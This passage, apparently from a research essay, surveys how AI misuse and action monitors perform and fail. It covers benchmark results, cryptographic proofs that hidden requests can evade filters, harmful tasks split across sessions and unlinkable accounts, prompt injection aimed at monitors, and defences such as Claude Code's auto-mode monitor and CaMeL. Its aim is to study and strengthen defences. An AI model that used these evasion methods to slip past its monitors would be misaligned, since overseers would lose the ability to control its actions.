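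Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias depended on the code's position in the conversation. A developer can easily avoid most of it by sending the work to a fresh copy of the model, as Armstrong and colleagues did with prompts. But a fresh copy can still favour its own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own answers even when grading against a detailed checklist, especially when they recognised the answers as theirs.

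### Choosing the second model

The formula shows why a developer shouldn't simply pick the monitor with the lowest miss rate. Suppose the guarded model misses 5% of attacks. A monitor that also misses 5%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, lets 2.6% of attacks succeed. A monitor that misses 10%, but whose misses are independent of the model's, lets only 0.5% succeed.

The best evidence supports giving the monitor different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that adding a probe helped more than adding a second reader of the same text. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested models that checked payments and found that false evidence misled only the monitors that read it. Monitors with other records could still flag the payment.

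The case for different training data is more indirect, since none of these experiments varied only the data. Two monitors trained from the same constitution will probably both pass whatever it doesn't cover, so both the written rules and the examples should differ.

Using a monitor from a different company seems to help less than one might expect. Whether two models came from the same company had a small effect in Kim and colleagues' data, and Claude and Llama missed the same distorted prompt. The monitor also has to be good at the job. In the Bergeron experiment, a copy of GPT-3.5 protected GPT-3.5 better than the smaller Mistral 7B did.

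A developer can compare candidate monitors by collecting attacks that beat the guarded model and counting how many each monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate. This becomes impractical when misses are very rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* describes this problem for software on which lives depend. If two models each missed 0.1% of attacks independently, both would miss one attack in a million. To be 95% confident that the joint rate was that low, a developer would need to run about three million test attacks without a joint miss.

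## What a monitor cannot judge

Counting the attacks that get past a monitor shows how often it fails, but not whether a better monitor would have caught them. Some attacks get through because the monitor misinterprets the text, which a more capable model might not do. Others get through because judging the text would take more computation than the monitor can do. In other cases, nothing in the text distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, so judging it requires information from elsewhere.

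### Asking a general model whether a question is harmful

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares five specialised guards with six general chat models on BELLS, a benchmark that the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) uses to test supervision systems. The chat models got only a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

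The test had 990 plain questions, a third of them harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. It also had more than 5,000 questions in jailbreak form. Some of these had altered characters, others put the question in a story, and a program had rewritten the rest until they worked. The overall score is

score = ¼ · (jailbreaks caught) + ¼ · (plain harmful questions caught) + ½ · (1 − false positive rate)

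A monitor that never flags anything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything.

| System | Type | Plain harmful questions caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless questions flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
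| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's main table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. Its breakdown by type of harm shows which is which.)

All six general models scored higher than all five guards. LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no plainly worded harmful questions, so it had apparently learned to recognise the style of jailbreaks rather than the danger in a request. The best guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with elaborate instructions. Mariaccia and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson", AI researchers' phrase for the finding that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

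The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were designed to detect jailbreaks, and chat models already refuse many plainly harmful questions. GPT-4 also helped label the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage. The score ignored false alarms on harmless questions in jailbreak form.

General models didn't always do better than specialized ones. They caught only 3% to 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice, while Lakera Guard caught 43% and Meta's Llama Guard 4, tested only on plain questions, caught 47%. The instruction didn't explain why asking for advice might be harmful, so the general models' low scores probably reflect a different definition of harm more than poor understanding.

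A chat model may recognise that a question is harmful and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the questions it had classed as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. CeSIA's post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes the same behaviour in Grok. A second copy of the same model can therefore add protection as a monitor, even though it understands no more than the first.

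### The comparison a year later

By 2026, the best specialised guards had caught up with general models on plain questions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, a difference small enough to be chance, and took almost four times as long.

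General models still did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. This time the test included harmless requests written in jailbreak form and counted flagging them as an error. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard caught more jailbreaks than any other system but also flagged most of the harmless requests, so it would block many harmless users who write in an unusual way.

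| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Newer or larger models from the same company mostly raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more jailbreaks. For the GPT and Ministral pairs, some of the difference may come from flagging less overall, since the model with fewer false alarms also missed more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer improvement on its predecessor, because it caught about as many jailbreaks with little more than half the false alarms. The larger gpt-oss model instead caught more jailbreaks than the smaller one (88.2% compared with 67.3%) but raised more false alarms.

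Dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection, which is text that a model is supposed to process but instead obeys as an instruction. The detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether the text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection, so better instructions might narrow the gap.

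The median system caught 11.6% of harmful requests disguised by turning their words into pictures made of characters. The two detectors that caught most of these requests also flagged most harmless requests in the same form. The benchmark doesn't test whether a chat model could read and answer such requests, and missing them would do no harm if it couldn't.

### When a small model is enough

In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B did almost as well as the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which seems to contradict the bitter lesson. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't use general Llama models because they failed to give a usable yes-or-no answer more than half the time. Armstrong and colleagues' voting procedure may have avoided this problem by discarding answers in the wrong form.

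Their task was also easier because the monitor could reject a prompt just for looking like a jailbreak without hurting its results. On the 2026 benchmark, a monitor that did this would have raised many false alarms. A small monitor can be enough when the subject is stable and the developer has trained the monitor for it, as with Qwen3Guard, or when disguise alone is a good reason to block a prompt. A monitor that has to allow harmless requests in strange forms needs to understand what the user is asking for.

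### A message that takes time to open

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for at least some guarded models, somebody can hide a request from a monitor that understands language as well as the model but has much less time to compute. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a locked message that the sender can make quickly but that nobody else can open without a certain amount of computation. Using more computers doesn't open it faster, because each step needs the result of the one before.

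The standard puzzle comes from Rivest and colleagues (1996). The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and chooses how many steps *t* the puzzle should take. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Everybody else has to square *r* and take the remainder, *t* times in a row. The sender knows *p* and *q* and can first calculate

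*e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)

and then find the solution as *r*^*e* mod *n*, which takes few steps even if *t* is enormous.

For example, take *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Then *n* is 55, and squaring *r* ten times mod *n* gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The sender calculates *e* = 1,024 mod 40 = 24 and gets the same result from 2²⁴ mod 55 = 16. With such small numbers, anybody could find *p* and *q* and use the shortcut. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is expected to find them from *n*.

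### The theorem about requests

Ball and colleagues consider a program that can write many different innocent prompts, which the filter must let through. They prove that for any such program, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter's developer may try out prompts on the model during training, but the filter can't look inside the model when judging a prompt.

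The proof builds both the harmful prompts and the model that obeys them:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and encrypts a forbidden request with the solution as the key. With some extra mathematics, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits.
2. A program that writes prompts uses random digits to choose each word. The attacker runs the innocent program with the digits from step 1 instead, and it writes an ordinary, innocent-looking prompt.
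3. The specially built model knows the innocent program. It works out from the words of the prompt which digits the program must have used.
4. The model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If a prompt contains no hidden request, the model answers it normally.
5. A filter that is much too slow to solve the puzzle can't tell the attacker's digits from random ones. It therefore can't tell the attacker's prompt from an innocent one either, since the same program wrote both.

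Step 3 is difficult because a word alone may not show which digits produced it. To choose a word with a probability of three quarters, for example, the program needs two random binary digits, and three of their four combinations lead to that word. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the undetermined part into the choice of the next words, so that the whole prompt reveals all the digits.

### The theorem about answers

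A filter that reads answers can often catch what a request filter missed. In the construction above, the model answers the hidden request in plain words, so such a filter could still block the answer. Ball and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the answer.

The theorem states that for any language model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful by that measure but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. An efficient filter may take longer to run than the model, but not exponentially longer. The proof hides a puzzle in the random choices behind the answer, and makes the puzzle too long for any such filter to solve.

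The measure of harm represents an answer's effects in the world, so it can take longer to compute than either the model or the filter. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that an answer filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more relevant to an answer whose bad effects nobody can foresee than to one that openly explains how to make a weapon.

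### What the theorems prove about real models

Both theorems prove that certain models can exist, not that anyone has deployed one. A request filter fails on the constructed model because that model searches harmless-looking prompts for hidden puzzles and acts on what it finds. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological", but they compare it to a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that looked artificial until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

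*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes the theorems as a construction of models for which filtering fails. This is more accurate than Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which goes further than the theorems by applying them to every filter-based system. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee. For example, an outside auditor who can't see inside a model can't promise that a much faster filter will work with whatever model a company uses with it.

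Like the models in the construction, real models can do more computation than the small monitors that guard them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, tested two older guard models on 1,097 known jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them in their original form and between 66% and 88% when they were encoded in simple ways. ShieldGemma missed 79% in their original form, and encoding made less difference. This supports the worry about unequal computing power, but a developer can train a guard to recognise simple codes or block them, whereas the theorem's prompts would give the guard nothing to recognise.

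The theorems also assume that the filter is outside the model. A linear probe reads the guarded model's activations, so it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. The model solves it, and the decrypted request must then exist somewhere inside the model. The proof for request filters therefore doesn't apply to probes.

Probes could still fail. A probe is trained on ordinary exchanges to recognize harmful requests from the model's activations, and a model that decrypts a request might represent it differently. If the model runs a separate program to solve the puzzle, the probe has access only to the result. And if the harm depends on consequences that the model hasn't worked out, the activations may contain no sign of it. A probe therefore makes up for the filter's lack of computing time only when the guarded model does the work itself.

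Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model it guards, along with access to that model's internals. Their theorems show that a filter without these can fail, but they don't prove the conclusion for every model. A probe can run with little added computation because the model it guards does most of the computation.

### Programs and Rice's theorem

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *LLM Censorship* that some judgements are impossible however much time a monitor has. They start from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

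Suppose a program searches for a number with some unusual property and deletes the user's files if it finds one. The program is harmless only if no such number exists. A monitor that could always tell whether such programs are harmful could therefore tell whether any search will succeed, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general. Chat models write and read programs, so the same limit applies to their monitors.

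The theorem matters less in practice than it seems to. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. It also rules out only a monitor that judges every program correctly. A monitor can still recognise most harmful programs and block any it can't judge, though it will then block some harmless ones too.

### All or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues' other result applies to texts of limited length and a monitor that sees only the answer. It assumes that the guarded model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know any such code, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the reader can decode it.

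A monitor that must block every text a user could decode into a forbidden one has to forbid either everything or nothing. Suppose it allows "The roses need water" and forbids the recipe for a poison. There is a reversible code that swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged, and a user who knows that code would read the sentence about roses as the recipe. The monitor can't rule this out, so it has to forbid the sentence. The same argument works for every other text it allows.

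The user would need to know the code, but to write one that turns this particular recipe into a sentence about roses, somebody would need the recipe already. Glukhov and colleagues similarly point out that attackers usually don't know in advance what the model will write. Attackers would therefore need a code that works on any text, and ordinary encryption produces gibberish, which a monitor can block. Ball and colleagues' construction removes this protection in principle, because it hides a message in normal prose and doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret.

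An exchange classifier reads the whole exchange, so if the user describes the code in the request, it has both the code and the coded answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that their all-or-nothing result then no longer applies. The monitor still has to decode the answer, which takes computation, or treat the request for a code as suspicious. Blocking all codes would also stop a student who wants help with a cryptography exercise.

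Reading the exchange doesn't help the monitor if the code never appears in it. A model could have learned the code in training or agreed on it with a user elsewhere. Ball and colleagues prove in the 2025 version of their paper that even filters with more computing power than the model can fail if the model and an attacker share a secret key. These results are more worrying when a model actively works against its monitor than when a user has tricked the model.

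### The same words from two people

A monitor can also interpret a request correctly and still be unable to judge whether to allow it. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples to explain why its biology filter blocks some legitimate research, and warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary science.

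If an honest researcher and an attacker send exactly the same text, every monitor that reads only the text has to treat them alike. It can only decide whether to allow the request for everybody. Let *q* be the share of people sending it who mean harm, *L* the loss from helping one of them, and *B* the loss from blocking one honest person. Blocking is better when

*q* · *L* > (1 − *q*) · *B*

If one in 10,000 people who send a request means harm, refusing it is justified only if a misuse would be more than 9,999 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. That may well be true of a request that could help someone start an epidemic, but it probably isn't true of one that could help someone pick a lock. A better classifier can identify more precisely what a request is about, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh misuse against mistaken refusals.

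Information about the sender can help to judge a request when its text is not enough. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes dividing risky knowledge into categories and setting a form of verification for each. If somebody asks about the surface proteins of a virus, the system recognises the category and checks whether that person has the required biosafety certification. If not, it can ask them to complete the verification, log the conversation more closely or refuse. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program follows the same principle.

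The monitor then only has to recognise the subject, which is much easier than recognising intent. But somebody has to check the credentials, and the check excludes amateurs, students and researchers at institutions the company doesn't know. Verification also shows only who people are and where they work, not what they plan to do. A qualified biologist could misuse the access, or a thief could take over the account.

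### Harm in pieces

An attacker could collect harmless pieces of a harmful task from a chat model in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with a novel by Isaac Asimov, in which robots that can't harm people help poison somebody because each does only one innocent-looking part of the job. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines such an attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful aim, although none achieves it alone.

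If an attacker splits a harmful request across several conversations, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time can judge every piece correctly and still miss the harm. However, the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. The more of the plan the attacker must already know, the less the chat model contributes.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested this danger in nine models, using two harmful tasks that experts had divided into parts. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half of what the task required. When the models received all the parts in a single message, 18.7% of attacks succeeded. This rose to 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and to 37.4% when each went to a fresh conversation. The models refused less often when they saw less of the whole task. For two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4,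 dividing the task made no meaningful difference.

Isak and Dressman propose a monitor that keeps a record for each user. Experts first list the components of various harmful projects. After each conversation, the monitor permanently marks the components that the user obtained, whatever reason the user gave. When a user has collected a large enough share of the components for one project, the monitor flags the account.

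This design is hard to disrupt with unrelated conversations, because they neither add nor remove marks. In the team's tests, a monitor that compressed the user's history into a summary became less accurate when harmless conversations diluted the evidence. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes another method, which searches earlier sessions for related requests before judging a new one.

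A permanent record can also count against honest people. Suppose a project has five components and the monitor flags anyone who has collected at least three. If an ordinary user has a 10% chance of picking up each component over a year, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.9%. If someone's job involves similar work and the chance for each component is 30%, the chance of a false alarm rises to 16%. Such a flag is a better reason to have a person review the account than to close it automatically.

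### Accounts that nobody can connect

Isak and Dressman's monitor assumes that the attacker uses one account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when an attacker spreads the requests over accounts that the company can't connect.

The central argument compares two situations. In one, three strangers who never meet each ask for a different piece of a harmful project. In the other, a single attacker uses three accounts to ask for the same pieces in the same words at the same times. The company's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies on them must act the same way in both, either blocking the strangers or helping the attacker. This holds even if the monitor understands every request perfectly and has unlimited computing time.

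The outcome then depends on how honest people use the service. If they ask for such pieces from long-standing accounts while the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can be stricter with new accounts. If honest requests also come from new accounts, it loses this clue. Suppose that a project needs four pieces and the monitor may refuse only 1% of honest requests for them. If it can't distinguish the attacker's requests and refuses at random, all four pieces get through on the first attempt with a probability of

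(1 − 0.01)⁴ ≈ 96%

Sun and colleagues proved that, for any fixed, low limit on false alarms, an attacker's chance of success approaches 100% with more retries, even against the best possible monitor of this kind. They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks. Each defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits on refusing honest requests, which were 1% for requests for the same pieces and 0.5% for unrelated requests.

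These results assume that attackers can easily get new accounts and that the company can't link them. The company partly controls both. It can ask for a verified identity or a payment, or make new accounts wait before they can use the strongest model. Each measure also puts off honest users, and identity checks reduce their privacy. The company can limit these drawbacks by requiring the measures only for subjects where misuse would do the most damage.

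## Keeping hostile text from steering the monitor

The attacks in the previous section hide the harm from the monitor. Attackers can also write instructions for how the monitor should judge the text. This is prompt injection aimed at the monitor, and readers used it to get past Armstrong and Gorman's monitor in 2022.

A monitor model receives the developer's instructions, the text to judge and usually a request for the verdict as a single sequence of tokens. The model has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in how it is built stops it from following instructions that appear in the text it is judging. An attacker can therefore make part of that text look like a message from the developer.

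### The comparison with databases

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's post, compared the problem to SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website finds customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it and, for example, delete every record. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command.

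Nesov thought the monitor was doomed without a similar separation. He proposed giving the model several input and output channels, each with its own role. He was unsure how to train such a model but thought fine-tuning might be enough.

Simon Willison (2022), a programmer who writes about AI security, had made a similar argument three months earlier in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, responding to proposals that a second model check the first model's input or output for prompt injection. His favourite counterexample was an attack by Marco Bueno that contained one instruction for the guarded model and another telling the detector to report nothing.

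Willison also argued that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Programmers know that the correct fix for SQL injection works, but nobody understands language models well enough to know whether a patch is complete. A filter would also cause false alarms, since a translation service that blocked prompt injections couldn't translate an article about them.

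This argument is strongest when a single success does irreversible damage. It is weaker for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which are meant to stop attackers from getting the many good answers that a long project needs. Willison conceded that 95% might be enough for some applications, and suggested that a person could confirm especially dangerous steps.

Three years later, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that even the comparison with databases is too optimistic. A database treats commands and data differently, so programmers could enforce the distinction, but a language model only predicts the next token. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he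 considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers should limit what a confused model can do.

### Marking the text and ranking instructions

The simplest remedy is to mark where the judged text begins and ends. Armstrong suggested putting the same random sequence of fifteen characters before and after it. Capital letters alone allow about 1.7 × 10²¹ sequences, so an attacker can't guess the right one and fake the end of the text. But even if the model correctly identifies where the text ends, it can still follow an instruction inside it. Beth Barnes doubted that the random sequences would work against long prompts, and suggested limiting the length as well.

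Another reader, Julian Bradshaw, put a ">" in front of every line of a prompt that had got past the monitor, and the monitor then rejected it. The prompt's author soon found another prompt that passed, although Gorman wasn't convinced that the new one was unsafe. David C recommends marking as a way to make attacks harder, and warns against products that claim to stop them.

Developers can also train a model to give some sources of text more authority than others. Many companies now let developers put their instructions in a separate "system prompt", which the model is meant to rank above the user's text. Willison noted in a 2024 update to his essay that system prompts had not proved completely reliable.

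Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison discussed in June 2026, suggests a reason. Chat models receive text tagged as coming from the developer, the user or the model itself, but they also seem to infer the source from the writing style. Attacks that imitated the style of a model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average. When the researchers rewrote the same content in a different style, the figure fell to 10%. The models had apparently learned to trust text that sounds like their own reasoning.

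Training has still helped a great deal. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. These figures are for the models acting as agents, not as monitors. Schneier thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case. A reader objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

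### A monitor that can only return a score

Bergeron's monitor writes a critique that becomes part of the guarded model's input. An attacker who controls such a monitor might use it to pass instructions to the guarded model. If the monitor returns only a number, the attacker can't pass instructions through it and can at most make it return the wrong number.

A trained classifier has no written instructions for an attacker to override, because its rules are in its parameters. But an attacker can still look for wording that lowers the score it assigns. Restricting what a monitor can output limits the damage if it is manipulated, but doesn't make its verdicts more reliable.

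What a monitor scores also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compared monitors that judge a conversation's content with monitors that judge the agent's actions, using 2,828 records in which an agent came across a planted instruction and either obeyed or ignored it. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The monitors that judged actions reached 0.99, while those that judged content reached only 0.52.

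The test's design explains much of this gap. The harmless records contained the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, so a monitor could tell them apart only by the agent's behaviour. Still, an agent that reads a hostile web page and ignores it has done nothing wrong, and a monitor that blocks it makes the agent less useful.

One monitor in the benchmark uses two models. The first picks out relevant quotations from the record, and the second scores only those quotations. The second model has less to read, but a quotation can still contain an instruction.

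### A critic that doesn't see the web page

The remaining option is to keep untrusted text away from the monitor. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google does this in its browser. Google's Gemini model can act as an agent in Chrome, for example by putting a T-shirt in a shopping cart. The model that plans these steps has to read web pages, so an instruction planted in a product review might mislead it.

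Before Chrome carries out a step, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page can't influence it directly. If it rejects the step, it sends feedback to the planner, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

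An attacker may still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner has read the page and chooses the action that the critic judges. The critic also has less information than the planner. If a fake review persuades the planner to buy the worse of two T-shirts, adding it to the cart still matches what the user asked for.

Google therefore combines the critic with other limits. Chrome restricts the agent to websites that are relevant to the task, and a component that, like the critic, doesn't see web content decides which sites are relevant. The agent is also supposed to ask before it buys anything or sends a message. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) gives much the same description of the critic, which still reads only metadata. Neither account gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the critic stops or how often it blocks a sensible step.

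### Auto mode in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Claude writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask for approval before each command or file change, but users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In auto mode, a monitor approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude can still read files and edit the project's own files without the monitor's approval, since users can review and undo such edits.

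The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent is trying to run. A program first removes everything the tools have returned, such as files and web pages, because strangers' text enters the conversation through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website, and the agent tries to follow it. The monitor can see that the user didn't ask for this, even though it never sees the file.

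The program also removes what Claude has written, so that Claude can't persuade the monitor to approve an action by claiming, for instance, that the user has already agreed to it.

Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the monitor also read Claude's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a collection of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The chosen version doesn't see tool results, so if a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude tries to cancel job "abc123", the monitor can't tell whether Claude looked up the ID or invented it.

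When Claude delegates part of a task to another agent, that agent receives Claude's instructions as if they came from a user. The whole task would look authorised to a monitor that saw only those instructions. Anthropic therefore has the monitor check the task when Claude delegates it, while the real user's request is still visible.

The monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, is a two-stage cascade. The first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second stage reads the same text and reasons before it decides.

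| Test | Sample | Error, first stage only | Error, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data to outsiders, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. Withholding hostile text from the monitor doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

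After a refusal, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block, so a false alarm usually leads only to another attempt. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, a person has to take over, and if nobody is available, the program stops.

Withholding text from the monitor doesn't protect the agent, Claude, which still reads the hostile page. A separate detector scans tool results and warns Claude about suspicious ones. To succeed, an attack must get past this detector, mislead Claude and produce an action that looks acceptable to the monitor, which hasn't seen the hostile text.

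### What changed by August

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large.

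Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, also planted synthetic attacks in records of real programming work. The monitor missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward, though Anthropic doesn't give the sample size. The main improvement was to give the monitor more information, such as whether Claude is sending code to a public or private destination. A monitor can therefore be given too little information as well as too much, and the developer has to find information that is useful and hard for an attacker to manipulate.

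Anthropic also added a category of actions that the monitor should never approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. The monitor doesn't have to settle the difficult question of consent for these actions, but it still has to recognise them.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about what the monitor added. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

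Willison agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent evidence. Later that month, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode with an attack that relied on files in the agent's surroundings instead of planted instructions. Willison's position has changed little since 2022, and he still prefers a sandbox, a closed environment in which fixed rules limit the files and websites an agent can reach.

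### Restricting instead of judging

A sandbox makes some actions impossible, whether or not a model judges them suspicious. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies this idea to the data inside an agent's task. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after what he called "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

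CaMeL builds on Willison's own "dual LLM" proposal of 2023, which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest bill:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the plumber's latest email, gets the amount from it and pays that amount to the plumber's saved account.
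2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, nothing happens, because the program has no step that does this. However, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that planning first protects only the choice of actions, not the data in them. The email could still state a false amount, and to prevent that, someone has to write a suitable rule for step 4.

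In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much planning first and the rules about data each contribute. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Pairing each of the 16 tasks with nine attacks gives 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the user's task would never include, so planning first is generally enough. Stopping the attack in the other 47 depends on the rules about data.

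They also found a gap in CaMeL's labels. If a program changes a variable only when the user's bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance isn't low. CaMeL doesn't label that variable, because the step that would have changed it never ran. Garby and colleagues built their own system and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its labels also follow these hidden flows, except for what someone can learn from whether a program finishes.

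### What the restrictions cost

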